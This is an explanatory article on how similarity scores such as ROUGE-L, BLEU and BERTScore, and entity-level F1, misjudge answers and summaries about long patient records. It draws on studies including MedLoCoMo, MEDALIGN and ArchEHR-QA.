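Suppose a patient with heart failure was admitted to hospital twice. In March the doctors increased her furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, from 20 mg to 40 mg, and in October from 40 mg to 80 mg. Somebody asks how the dose changed at the last admission, and the reference answer is "furosemide was increased from 40 mg to 80 mg for fluid overload".

In this example, the reference answer describes a dose change in October, "furosemide was increased from 40 mg to 80 mg for fluid overload". One system answers from the March notes instead, "furosemide was increased from 20 mg to 40 mg for fluid overload". Another answers correctly, "the team doubled her Lasix to 80 mg because she was retaining fluid". Lasix is a brand name for furosemide. The March answer scores 0.83 on ROUGE-L and 0.49 on BLEU-4, while the correct answer scores 0.32 and 0. The March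 answer matches 11 of the reference's 12 words, including "40", which is the new dose in March and the old dose in October.

A person could easily miss this error too, because everything in the March answer did happen to this patient and would turn up in a search of the notes.

According to the *EHRNote-ChatQA* instructions for writing wrong multiple-choice options, an option works best when it differs from the right answer in a single respect, such as which admission an event belongs to. Such an option will nearly always score high on similarity to the right answer.

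*MedLoCoMo* (2026) is a benchmark built around this difficulty. It has 100 patient timelines with about 30 admissions each, based on MIMIC-IV, the successor to the MIMIC-III hospital database. A language model turned the notes from each admission into a conversation between a doctor and the patient, then wrote questions with reference answers of at most ten words. Some questions can be answered from a single admission, while others require evidence from several, such as those about how a condition progressed or how often something happened.

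The benchmark reports token F1, a simple similarity score that combines precision and recall over the words two answers share. It also reports the share of answers that an LLM judge accepted. Here are three of the models, with all figures in percent:

| | One admission: token F1 | One admission: judged correct | Several admissions: token F1 | Several admissions: judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
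| GPT-5.1 | 28.2 | 88.4 | 14.1 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 40.4 | 80.8 | 11.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.8 | 72.1 | 17.9 | 44.6 |

All three models did much worse when the evidence lay in several admissions. On questions about one admission, GPT-5.1 has the most answers judged correct but the lowest token F1, probably because it writes fuller answers, which lose precision against a ten-word reference. On questions about several admissions, token F1 and the judge rank the models in the same order, so token F1 is of some use there. But if we average the two kinds of question, token F1 ranks the models in the opposite order to the judge.

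### A large gain in accuracy and a small one in BERTScore

Akinrele and colleagues used the same timelines in a study that included BERTScore. They asked four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 1,000 of the questions and varied how much of the patient's history each model received. They estimate that a timeline averages about 35,000 tokens, though *MedLoCoMo*'s count is more than twice that.

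In one setup, the model received only the most recent admissions, up to 7,000 tokens. In another, called hybrid, it received the same amount of text, but a search program selected whichever passages and extracted facts from the whole history were most similar to the question. According to an LLM judge, Qwen3-8B answered 31.6% of the questions correctly with recent notes only and 52.6% with the hybrid selection. Its BERTScore rose from 0.86 to 0.87.

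The number of correct answers rose by 210, but BERTScore rose by only about 0.01. Across all four models and five set-ups, BERTScore stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, while judged accuracy ranged from about 10% to 62%.

The score floor explains some of this, since Akinrele and colleagues didn't rescale their BERTScores, and the recurring vocabulary of a long record probably explains some too. The models had to cite the passages they relied on, so it was possible to check whether they had used the right admissions. When they were given only recent notes, their citations covered on average 11.1% of the admissions that held the evidence, compared with 47.9% for the hybrid selection. Some answers cited nothing, which counts as zero, so not every failure was an answer from the wrong admission. Still, when a model is given only the last few admissions, those notes will often contain the right drug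 or diagnosis but in the wrong circumstances.

Accuracy also depended on how far back the evidence was. With recent notes, Qwen3-8B got 83.8% right when the evidence was in one of the last three admissions and 36.1% when it was 21 or more admissions back.

Mistral-7B had the lowest accuracy on the *MedLoCoMo* questions because it often failed to answer. Given as much of the history as would fit, it returned a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions, and the judge accepted 55.3% of those, or about 99. Akinrele and colleagues counted the failures as wrong when calculating accuracy, but BERTScore needs two texts to compare, so its average covers only the 179 valid answers. A system that fails on many long inputs can therefore still have a respectable BERTScore. To interpret that score, readers also need the number of unanswered questions, which the paper reports.

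No clinician checked the grades in this study, and the conversations are tidier than real notes. A second judge model generally gave higher accuracies, but hybrid selection remained among the best set-ups. Grading errors of that size don't explain a 21-point difference.

### Words that turn up everywhere

*Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) includes a smaller experiment on real records, using 83 of MEDALIGN's clinician-written instructions. The records average about 78,000 tokens. Several methods each selected about 20 sentences from the record, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered using those sentences and the five latest events.

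Basu scored the answers with an LLM judge and by token overlap, which counts an answer as correct if it contains at least half the words of the expected answer. One selection method used a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and a sentence together and rates how relevant the sentence is. With this method, eight answers (9.6%) counted as correct under token overlap and one (1.2%) under the LLM judge.

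In one example, a model was asked whether a patient takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that the record lists at 10 mg daily. The model replied, "Lisinopril is mentioned in the medication assessment section." The reply got a full token-overlap score because it contains the word "lisinopril", but the judge rejected it for not answering the question.

Token overlap erred in the other direction on Basu's own selection method, crediting seven answers (8.4%) where the judge credited 21 (25.3%). As a result, token overlap ranked the cross-encoder first among the six methods that Basu scored both ways, while the judge ranked it joint last.

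The measure of search success had the same weakness. Basu counted a search as successful if any selected sentence shared one word of four or more letters with the reference answer. An ordinary keyword search met that standard 98.8% of the time. When a separate model checked whether a selected sentence agreed in meaning with the evidence, the figure was 45.8%. Words like "blood" or "daily" appear so often in a record of 78,000 tokens that matching one is very weak evidence that the search worked.

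Basu also classified the 81 wrong answers that followed the keyword search. Only 1.2% were refusals. In 64.2%, the model reasoned correctly about the wrong sentence and gave a medically plausible answer. Plausible wrong answers like these use the same vocabulary as correct ones.

One odd result makes it risky to adopt the experiment's conclusions about the methods. When the model received the sentence labelled as evidence, plus the five latest events, it got only 10.8% right, well below the 25.3% for Basu's method, which usually failed to select the labelled sentence. Basu attributes this to many questions needing several events. Many of the labels, which also depend on shared words, may instead be wrong. The experiment used 83 questions and had no clinician among the graders, so it is better evidence that the two ways of scoring disagree than that any one method is best.

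### Questions the record can't answer

Missing information is easy to notice in a short note but much harder to notice in thousands of notes, both for a model and for whoever writes the reference answer. *MedLoCoMo* therefore includes questions that sound reasonable but have no answer in the timeline, one for every two answerable questions about a single admission. They all have the same reference answer, "the question is not answerable."

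Similarity to the reference refusal is a bad test of whether a model refused. Suppose the question is whether a lung mass is malignant, and the patient never had a biopsy. "Her notes do not include a biopsy" is a good answer, but it has a ROUGE-L of 0.17. "The mass is not malignant" is invented and dangerous, but it scores 0.60 because it shares "the", "is" and "not" with the reference, in that order.

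*MedLoCoMo* avoids the problem by leaving unanswerable questions out of token F1 and separately reporting how often a model declined to answer, in whatever words. Akinrele and colleagues also had the judge grade refusals by meaning, but their BERTScore averages include the 286 unanswerable questions in the sample. The four small models correctly declined only 14.8% to 33.5% of these on average, depending on the set-up, and each invented answer still contributed at least the score floor to the BERTScore average.

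### What the reference leaves out

Even when a question has an answer, a long record usually contains more true and relevant facts than the reference does. Discharge summaries are an extreme case, and Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, measured how far a physician's summary and the notes behind it differ. They took 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, had models write a summary from the notes, and compared it with the physician's. Their method, FairSumEval, sorts the facts in both summaries into a map. A language model does the work in three steps:

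1. It splits each summary into atomic facts, meaning single claims such as one dose or one finding.
2. It checks each fact against the notes that the summarising model received. A fact counts as supported only if the notes contain every meaningful detail, and the checker has to quote the passage.
3. It checks each fact against the other summary by the same rule.

A fact in both summaries is a match. A fact only in the physician's summary is an omission by the model, and a fact only in the model's summary is an addition. Each fact is either supported by the notes or not, which makes six categories. The table shows the counts for Llama-3.3-70B. Matches have two counts because the two lists of facts don't pair off one to one.

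| | Supported by the notes | No support found |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's facts that the model's summary covers | 2,091 | 516 |
| Physician's facts that it omits | 4,210 | 26,705 |
| Model's facts that the physician's summary covers | 3,240 | 946 |
| Model's facts that it added | 3,574 | 2,657 |

The physicians' summaries contain 33,522 facts, and the checker found support for 6,301 of them, or 18.8%. A model that reproduced every supported fact would still miss about four-fifths of the facts in the summaries.

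The other facts may still be correct. Physicians decide on medication changes and follow-up as the patient leaves, and they learn things from talking to the patient. The notes in the study also left out laboratory tables, medication orders and a few types of note. For 86 of the admissions, the notes were too long for the models' input, so Dua and colleagues kept only the earliest ones. Dropping the later notes doesn't explain the result, because the share was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 admissions where all the notes fitted.

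The exact percentage depends on the checker. Five clinicians agreed with 19 of 20 of its decisions about support, but that sample is very small. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with 88% of about 800 decisions. If the second model were right whenever the two disagreed, and the same error rates held for the physicians' facts, the supported share would be roughly 28%, still a minority.

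To measure agreement between the summaries, Dua and colleagues compute an overlap separately for supported and unsupported facts:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{M}{|R| + |G| - M}$$

R is the set of the physician's facts of that kind, G is the set of the model's, and M is the average of the two match counts. For the supported facts in the table, M is 2,665.5, so the overlap is 2,665.5 / (6,301 + 6,814 − 2,665.5) = 0.255. The average over individual admissions is also 0.255. For unsupported facts it is 0.030.

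For Llama-3.3-70B, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.49 with the overlap on unsupported facts and 0.10 with the overlap on supported ones. For BLEU-4, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.04. Higher scores therefore went with better agreement on facts the model couldn't have found in its notes, and were almost unrelated to how well it reported the facts that were there. This is probably because most of the reference consists of unsupported facts. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L showed the same pattern for three other models, while BERTScore was less consistent.

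The 18.8% figure is about summaries and shouldn't be applied to answers. A question narrows what belongs in the answer, and a clinician who writes a reference answer normally works from the record. But the reference can still draw on different material from what the model received. In the recent-notes set-up of Akinrele and colleagues, for example, the model received 7,000 tokens while the references drew on whole timelines. A low score then reflects the choice of notes as well as the model's use of them.

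Facts that a model adds beyond the reference also matter in question answering. More than half of the supported facts in Llama's summaries were missing from the physicians' summaries, and any score based on the reference counts them as extra. Cahoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in answers, where most of the facts missing from the reference were true. The effect should be small for "what was her last potassium?" and large for "summarise her cardiac history", which is a request for a summary.

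Reference answers about long records can also be wrong. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions that span admissions in MIMIC-IV, includes a review of 120 questions that found problems with 78. In 16, the reference stated the opposite of the chart. For example, one stated that the patient had no pitting oedema (swelling that keeps a dent when pressed), although the examination had found it on both sides. Ten other questions about medication changes compared the wrong lists, such as drugs given in hospital with drugs prescribed at discharge. Software had extracted much of this information, and its mistakes went into the references. Scoring against these references penalises answers that follow the chart and rewards those that repeat the mistake.

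### Copied text

Clinicians often copy text from one note into the next, so a sentence from one admission can reappear in the notes of several later ones, sometimes after it has stopped being true. If the reference answer keeps the wording of the notes, a model that copies the sentence will match the reference more closely than a model that rephrases the current facts, whichever note the sentence came from.

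Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) showed in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* how strongly automatic scores can depend on copying. They studied 29 summaries from an older summarisation model, covering hospital stays of patients with HIV. Six clinicians checked the summaries' 245 sentences against the notes and marked the errors. Adams and colleagues then measured how closely various scores followed the share of errors in each sentence. They computed BERTScore against relevant sentences from the notes rather than a reference summary.

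BERTScore correlated only slightly more strongly with the clinicians' error rates (0.482) than did a simple measure of copying (0.457), the share of a sentence's words that also occur in the notes.

Copying was a fair guide to accuracy in this case because the model copied 95% of its words, and most of what it copied was right. But it also copied "Rest - as per assessment" word for word from an earlier note, which a clinician marked as a critical error because the patient was gravely ill by then. Any score that rewards overlap with the notes would rate that sentence highly.

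The scores become less reliable as models copy less. Adams and colleagues separately tested BARTScore, which rates a sentence by the probability a language model assigns it given the notes, on the quarter of sentences with the least copied text. The general-purpose version had a correlation of 0.30 on these sentences, although it had been the best single score overall. Two versions trained on clinical text reached 0.42 and 0.43. Newer language models tend to rephrase more, so results from a model that copied nearly everything may make the scores look more reliable than they would be on newer models' answers.

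Missing information was the hardest kind of error for all the scores to detect. Giving the scores the whole record didn't help. Across 42 variants, they correlated best with the clinicians' judgments, at 0.46 on average, when they compared each sentence with a few closely matching sentences from the notes. Results varied most when each score used as much of the full record as it could take, and the worst variant had a correlation of −0.17.

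### Texts that are too long for BERTScore

BERTScore is also limited by how much text its embedding model accepts. The default model for English is RoBERTa-large. Models of this type accept 510 tokens of text plus two special markers, and the software cuts off the rest, according to *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the BERTScore developers' page on PyPI. A newer implementation, described in Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, also trims texts that exceed a set maximum.

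BERTScore's limit of 510 tokens is about 350 to 400 words of ordinary English. Clinical text reaches it in fewer words because drug names break into several tokens. The 75-word answers in ArchEHR-QA and the ten-word references in *MedLoCoMo* fit easily, but a discharge summary often doesn't. If a summary has 900 tokens and lists the discharge medications in the last 300, a model could get every drug wrong without changing the BERTScore.

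This may also affect the FairSumEval results. The physicians' summaries average 168 facts, too many to fit in 510 tokens. If Dua and colleagues used the default model, their BERTScores reflect only the opening of each summary.

BERTScore's developers suggest using XLNet, which accepts much longer inputs. But each model has its own score floor, so a BERTScore from XLNet isn't comparable with one from RoBERTa.

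The default model cannot compare an answer with the entire record, since 510 tokens is about 1.5% of a 35,000-token timeline. BLEU and ROUGE-L can process the whole record, but the difference in length then largely determines the score. Landes, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization*, scored physicians' own discharge summaries against all the earlier notes from the same stays. ROUGE-L was 12.41 out of 100 and BLEU was 6.36. Even perfect copying would score low. A 500-word summary copied word for word, and in order, from 10,000 words of notes would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.05, giving a ROUGE-L below 10 out of 100.

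## How closely do the scores follow human judgments?

A score that sometimes ranks a wrong answer above a correct one may still be useful if it usually matches human ratings. Researchers test this by collecting human ratings for a set of answers, computing the scores for the same answers, and measuring how closely the two correspond. The result depends heavily on whether they compare whole systems or single answers.

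### Kendall's tau

Several of these studies use Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. In this invented example, clinicians rate the answers of four systems, and we compute each system's average BERTScore.

| System | Clinicians' average rating | Average BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| Q | 1.3 | 0.42 |
| R | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| S | 0.7 | 0.33 |

Four systems make six pairs. The clinicians and BERTScore agree on the order of five pairs and disagree only about P and Q. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order (C) minus the number in the opposite order (D), divided by the number of pairs among n systems:

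$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones.

If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2. A tau of 0.67 therefore means that five pairs in six are in the same order, and a tau of 0.30 means that 65% are, compared with 50% expected by chance. Tau does not measure how far apart two systems are, so the disagreement over P and Q lowers it as much as a disagreement over P and S would, although P and Q are only 0.01 apart on BERTScore.

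### Systems and single answers

*System-level agreement* means a score ranks whole systems as people do, using each system's average over many questions. *Item-level agreement* means it ranks single answers as people do. System-level agreement can be good even when item-level agreement is poor, because averaging cancels much of the noise.

Suppose system P really is better than system Q, and its answers score 0.05 higher on average. Differences in wording scatter the scores of each system's answers around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. On any one question, P's answer then outscores Q's only 64% of the time. Averaged over 100 questions, P comes out ahead more than 99.9% of the time. (This assumes that the scatter is normal and independent from answer to answer.)

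Averaging removes only errors that vary from one answer to the next. If Q always writes longer answers than the reference, it loses points on every question and the loss stays in the average. This may be why QwQ-32B had a slightly lower BERTScore than a less accurate model in the comparison by AlMannaa and colleagues.

Item-level results also depend on which items one compares. *RadEval* (2025), a study of scores for radiology reports, compared several scores with radiologists' counts of significant errors. Across all reports, neither BLEU nor BERTScore correlated significantly with the number of errors. When the study compared only reports on the same scan, both did, and they were among the three best scores. This is probably because some references are easier to match than others, so a BERTScore of 0.85 might be poor for one scan and good for another.

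### Twenty-eight systems and a hundred patient questions

The best evidence for similarity scores comes from Soni and Demner-Fushman. Their study covered 28 systems, of which 24 were entries to the 2025 ArchEHR-QA shared task and four were baselines. Each system received a patient's question and an excerpt from the clinical notes, and wrote an answer of up to 75 words that cited sentences in the excerpt.

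The raters came from a pool of 26 medical students. A physician reviewed each student's first five sets of ratings and corrected obvious mistakes. Three students then judged each answer independently on three criteria:

- **Whether it answers the question:** yes (2 points), partially (1) or no (0).
- **Whether it uses the evidence in the notes:** yes (1), no (0), or the notes refute it (−1).
- **Whether it uses general medical knowledge:** yes (1), no (0), or it conflicts with accepted knowledge (−1).

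Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked the systems using two methods. Pyramid adds up the points, while MACE is a statistical model that estimates how reliable each rater is and infers the most likely label for each answer. They also computed the similarity scores twice, once against the clinician's reference answer and once against a substitute made of the patient's question and the note sentences that experts had marked as essential. With such a substitute, nobody would have to write reference answers.

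With the clinicians' answers as references, BERTScore's ranking of the systems matched the students' ranking on "answers the question" with a tau of 0.56 under Pyramid and 0.52 under MACE. The 28 systems make 378 pairs, so a tau of 0.56 means that BERTScore and the students agreed on the order of about 295 pairs. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, had a tau of 0.44, or about 272 pairs. BERTScore did about as well on the use of general knowledge, with taus of 0.48 under Pyramid and 0.55 under MACE.

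This result is useful because a free program, using one short clinician-written answer per question, recovered much of a ranking that otherwise took 8,400 human judgments per criterion. The test was also fairly hard because the systems were close together, with nine of the 28 having average BERTScores between 40.2 and 42.5 out of 100.

Using the note sentences as the reference, with nothing else changed, gave very different results. On "answers the question", BLEU had a tau of −0.39, which means it put only about 115 of the 378 pairs in the right order, and reversing its ranking would have been more accurate. BERTScore's correlation also turned negative.

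The students' ratings suggest why. Answers got low ratings on this criterion mostly because they rephrased the notes, and so resembled them, without addressing the patient's question. One system had the lowest BERTScore of all 28 against the clinicians' answers (19.1) and the highest against the note sentences (57.8), as one would expect if it mostly copied from the notes.

For use of evidence, the pattern reversed, and the scores that measured overlap with the note sentences did best. SARI, a score designed for text simplification, had a tau between 0.55 and 0.66, clearly higher than the 0.33 to 0.39 for a check of whether the answers cited the right sentences. BLEU, at 0.31 to 0.44, was about level with that check, and ROUGE-L, at 0.26 to 0.38, was slightly below it. But the use-of-evidence criterion is easy to satisfy, because a single supported statement is enough for a "yes", whether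 or not the rest of the answer agrees with the notes, and 83% of the ratings were "yes".

### How far the raters agreed

The students often disagreed about individual answers. The table shows the share of answers on which all three chose the same label, the average agreement between pairs of students, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

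| | All three agree | Two students agree | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 40.2% | 58.1% | 0.347 |
| Uses the evidence | 66.0% | 76.5% | 0.222 |
| Uses general knowledge | 45.0% | 62.2% | 0.159 |

Many of the disagreements on the first criterion were about degree. When "partially" counts as "yes", all three students agree on 75.7% of the answers and kappa rises to 0.545. The low kappas on the other two criteria are partly due to lopsided labels. If nearly every answer gets a "yes", chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even when the raters usually agree.

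Although the students agreed completely on only 40% of the answers, their ranking of the systems was very stable. When Soni and Demner-Fushman kept only one of the three ratings for each answer and ranked the systems again, the new ranking on "answers the question" had a tau of 0.96 with the full one. That figure is somewhat inflated because the one rating is also part of the full set, but it still shows that averaging works well even when raters often disagree.

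Rater noise probably explains only a small part of the errors behind BERTScore's 0.56, because the rankings from one and three ratings per answer were much closer to each other than either was to BERTScore's ranking.

### What the students were asked to judge

An answer can be wrong and still be rated as answering the question. In the rating guidelines' worked example about a friend recovering from meningitis, the same answer gets a "yes" for answering the question and a "refutes" for its use of the evidence. According to the guidelines, the answer is direct and complete but wrong, because it says the meningitis was viral and the notes had ruled that out. A system that wrote confident, direct and false answers could therefore rank high on the criterion where BERTScore did best.

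The example also shows how hard these judgments are. The excerpt says that tests ruled out a herpes virus, but it also says that the patient's meningitis was "likely caused by a virus", so the answer may have been right after all.

The study has other limits that matter for long records. The raters were students without independent clinical experience, and nobody resolved their disagreements. The answers and excerpts were very short; the excerpt about the woman with the head injury had only eight sentences. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (2025), which introduced the patient cases, suggests full-length notes as a future extension.

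A system that reads a short excerpt has little opportunity to describe the wrong admission. The clinicians also wrote the reference answers from the excerpts the systems received, so the references contained little that a system couldn't have known. Both conditions favour similarity scores, and either may not hold for a longitudinal record.

Soni and Demner-Fushman found that the scores agreed better with human judgments for systems than for individual ratings, and they recommend using the scores to compare systems.

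### Single answers about long records

MEDALIGN (2023) tested item-level agreement on whole records. More than 80% of its records exceeded the best model's 32,000-token limit at the time. For each instruction, a clinician ranked the six models' responses by quality without knowing which model wrote which. Fleming and colleagues then ranked the same six responses by each automatic score, calculated tau for that instruction, and averaged the results.

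COMET had the highest average tau, at 0.37. It was trained on human ratings of translations and uses the source text as well as the reference. Here the source was a few passages that a keyword search selected from the record. BERTScore came next at 0.34, followed by METEOR at 0.32, a version of BLEU at 0.29 and ROUGE-L at 0.27. Two clinicians who ranked the same responses had an average tau of 0.44.

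Six responses make 15 pairs. Leaving ties aside, two clinicians agreed on the order of about 11 pairs, BERTScore and a clinician agreed on about 10, and random guessing would match a clinician on 7 or 8. On these figures, BERTScore is nearly as good as a second clinician, but there are two reasons for caution.

The clinicians ranked responses by quality, which differs from correctness. They marked as correct 65.0% of the responses from a version of GPT-4 that read the record in successive chunks and 60.1% from the version that read only the most recent part. Yet they ranked the second version slightly higher on average. A score could therefore match their rankings perfectly and still place the less accurate version first.

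Second, many of the pairs were easy. The six systems ranged from 31.7% to 65.0% correct, and COMET ranked GPT-4 above the Vicuña models and those above MPT-7B, as the clinicians did. It didn't reliably reproduce the clinicians' preferences among the three versions of GPT-4 or between the two sizes of Vicuña. A developer would usually want to make this kind of comparison, between one version of a system and the next.

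The score for a single answer depends a good deal on chance. For example, three clinicians each wrote a reference answer to an instruction about whether a patient had ever been on a statin, a type of cholesterol drug. One wrote, "Yes, this patient has been on pravastatin and simvastatin before." Another named the same two drugs and added that the patient stopped them because of muscle pain and because they didn't work. MPT-7B answered, "No, she has never been on a statin before."

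The wrong reply has a ROUGE-L of 0.42 when the first of these answers is the reference, higher than the other clinician's answer at 0.36. Its score drops to 0.07 with the other clinician's answer as the reference. Both references are correct, so whether the error can be detected from the score depends on which clinician wrote the reference.

### Other studies of single answers

More recent studies have found similar or weaker agreement on single answers, though none used long records. In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) had medical experts rate answers to patients' questions, some of which came with photographs of wounds or skin conditions. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared scores with clinicians' ratings of 31 clinical notes and 25 answers to health questions. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* used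 physicians' scores.

| | Measure of agreement | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming and colleagues | Kendall's tau | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Yim and colleagues, three English datasets | Kendall's tau | 0.18 to 0.38 | 0.10 to 0.18 | – |
| Bedi and colleagues | Intraclass correlation | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* | Spearman correlation | 0.41 | 0.33 | – |

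The rows aren't directly comparable because they use different measures. Spearman's correlation, for example, also compares rankings but usually gives a higher number than tau on the same data. Within each row, BERTScore does better than ROUGE-L.

The figures from Bedi and colleagues are the most favourable to BERTScore, which appears to match clinicians as well as they match one another. But with only 56 texts, the confidence interval for BERTScore runs from 0.05 to 0.67. The order of the scores also changed with the kind of text, as BERTScore did better than ROUGE-L on the answers (0.67 against 0.34) but worse on the notes (0.25 against 0.45).

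Scores generally agree better with human judgments of whole systems than of single answers. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) compared models' average BERTScores on short Arabic answers with the share of answers that people judged correct, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.715. The rare-disease study found 0.41 for single answers. The two studies used different questions, so only part of the gap comes from comparing whole systems instead of single answers.

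Yim and colleagues also found a case in which the scores failed to rank even whole sets of answers properly. They had several expert answers to each question about wound care, so they could treat one as a candidate and score it against the others. They scored GPT-4o's answers in much the same way:

| | Expert answers | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| English: BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| English: ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 |
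| English: BERTScore | 0.663 | 0.664 |
| English: experts' rating | 0.975 | 0.863 |
| Chinese: ROUGE-L | 0.225 | 0.496 |
| Chinese: experts' rating | 0.975 | 0.661 |

Experts clearly preferred other experts' answers, especially in Chinese, but every score was at least slightly higher for GPT-4o. The comparison was a little unfair, because GPT-4o's answers were compared with three references and the expert answers with two. That could explain the small differences in English, but it's less likely to explain why GPT-4o's ROUGE-L was more than twice as high in Chinese. GPT-4o probably wrote in a more uniform style than the experts did, and averaging can't remove that advantage.

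### Omissions and invented facts

A single correlation with overall quality doesn't show which errors a score detects. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2023) examines two kinds of error separately. Annotators with medical training compared machine-written notes and summaries with reference versions. They counted *omissions*, which are medical facts that the machine's text left out, and *invented facts*, which have no support in the source. The paper reports Pearson's correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, between each score and the rate of each error. A good score should have a strongly negative correlation, because it should fall as errors increase.

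| Dataset (number of texts) | ROUGE-L: omissions | ROUGE-L: invented facts | BERTScore: omissions | BERTScore: invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of doctor–patient dialogues (400) | −0.41 | −0.08 | −0.56 | −0.08 |
| Radiology summaries (182) | −0.69 | −0.29 | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Full consultation notes (54) | −0.79 | −0.56 | −0.79 | −0.49 |
| History sections (3,397) | −0.22 | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.24 |
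| Assessment sections (3,141) | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.39 |
| Examination sections (2,144) | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.22 |
| Results sections (540) | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| **Published average** | **−0.42** | **−0.27** | **−0.44** | **−0.26** |

On average, both scores correlated more strongly with omissions than with invented facts. Averaging the seven rows directly gives −0.39 and −0.40 for omissions, which is slightly weaker than the published figures but still stronger than for invented facts. The square of a Pearson correlation is the share of variation that two sets of numbers have in common, and for invented facts it is only about 7%.

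The contrast varies a lot around this average. It is large in the first three datasets, where annotators compared complete facts. It is slightly reversed in the history, assessment and examination sections, where they marked words and phrases. Those sections are a less clean test because people had written the reference notes by editing drafts from summarisation models, which makes word overlap more likely.

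How the scores are calculated explains much of the pattern. Omissions lower recall because they leave out words in the reference, while invented facts lower precision because they add words that aren't in it. Averaged over the datasets, ROUGE-L recall had a correlation of −0.45 with omissions and −0.20 with invented facts. For precision, the correlations were −0.23 and −0.34. The table above gives the correlations for F. In the dialogue dataset, the machine summaries averaged 15 words and the references 36, so the scores mostly reflected how much was missing.

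An invented fact can also be very short. An invented allergy might add only two words, while leaving out a patient's cardiac history might remove a whole sentence. The figures for invented facts don't cover every dangerous mistake, because the annotators counted wrong doses, ages and dates separately as incorrect facts.

The models that wrote these texts were already old in 2023 and often omitted information. Newer models tend to write fuller answers, so a score that mainly detects missing text may be less useful for judging them.

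*Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), a study of reports on dental scans, similarly found that BLEU and ROUGE-L follow clinicians' preferences more closely than factual consistency. Their correlations had a strength of 0.53 to 0.56 with preference and 0.43 to 0.45 with factual consistency. The paper recommends using the scores as quick indicators of preference and completeness, and having experts judge safety and correctness.

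### Ranking systems and certifying answers

These correlations justify using a similarity score, preferably BERTScore, to compare systems on the same questions, as long as clinicians have written good references and the systems write answers of similar length and style. Large differences are then likely to be real. Soni and Demner-Fushman suggest using scores this way to screen new systems and to notice when an update has made a system worse, with experts reviewing ambiguous or high-risk answers. The case is weaker for long records, because the best system-level evidence comes from short excerpts, and scoring against an incomplete reference, like the discharge summaries that Dua and colleagues studied, can favor the wrong content.

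These correlations don't make a high score evidence that a particular answer is correct. Tau measures only agreement in ranking, so it could be 1 even if every answer were wrong, as long as the score and the clinicians ranked the answers in the same order. In MEDALIGN, even the most accurate system's responses were incorrect 35% of the time. To rely on one answer about one patient, a clinician would need to know how often answers with that score are wrong, which a rank correlation doesn't measure.

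## How does entity-level F1 find missing and invented facts?

A similarity score treats a drug name as one word among many. *Entity-level F1* compares only the *clinical entities* in two answers, which are the drugs, diagnoses, findings, procedures and similar items they name. It combines two numbers, one that falls when an answer leaves entities out and one that falls when it adds them.

### From two answers to one score

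The calculation has four steps.

1. A program called a named-entity recogniser extracts the clinical entities from the reference answer and from the candidate answer.
2. A second program replaces each name with a code, so that different names for one thing become identical. This is *concept normalisation*. The codes often come from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a very large medical thesaurus run by the US National Library of Medicine. "Gastrointestinal bleed" and "GI haemorrhage", for example, share the code C0017181.
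3. The scorer compares the two sets of codes. A code in both sets is a true positive (TP), a code only in the candidate is a false positive (FP), and a code only in the reference is a false negative (FN).
4. The counts give precision, recall and their harmonic mean:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The reference in the running example was "apixaban was stopped on discharge because of a gastrointestinal bleed". If we count drugs and diagnoses, its entities are apixaban and gastrointestinal bleed. Answer A had warfarin instead of apixaban, and answer B was correct but used other words ("GI haemorrhage" and "Eliquis"). Suppose there is also an answer D, "she had a gastrointestinal bleed", which is true but omits the drug.

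| | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (wrong drug) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B, with normalisation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer B, without normalisation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer D (drug left out) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

With normalisation, the correct answer finally outscores the one with the wrong drug. Without it, answer B gets 0, just as it did on BLEU and ROUGE-L. Looking up each name in UMLS isn't quite enough here, because UMLS gives many brand names their own codes and records separately which ingredient they contain. The program has to follow that link to turn Eliquis into apixaban. (Answer C, which said that apixaban was *not* stopped, also scores 1.0, because "not" isn't an entity.)

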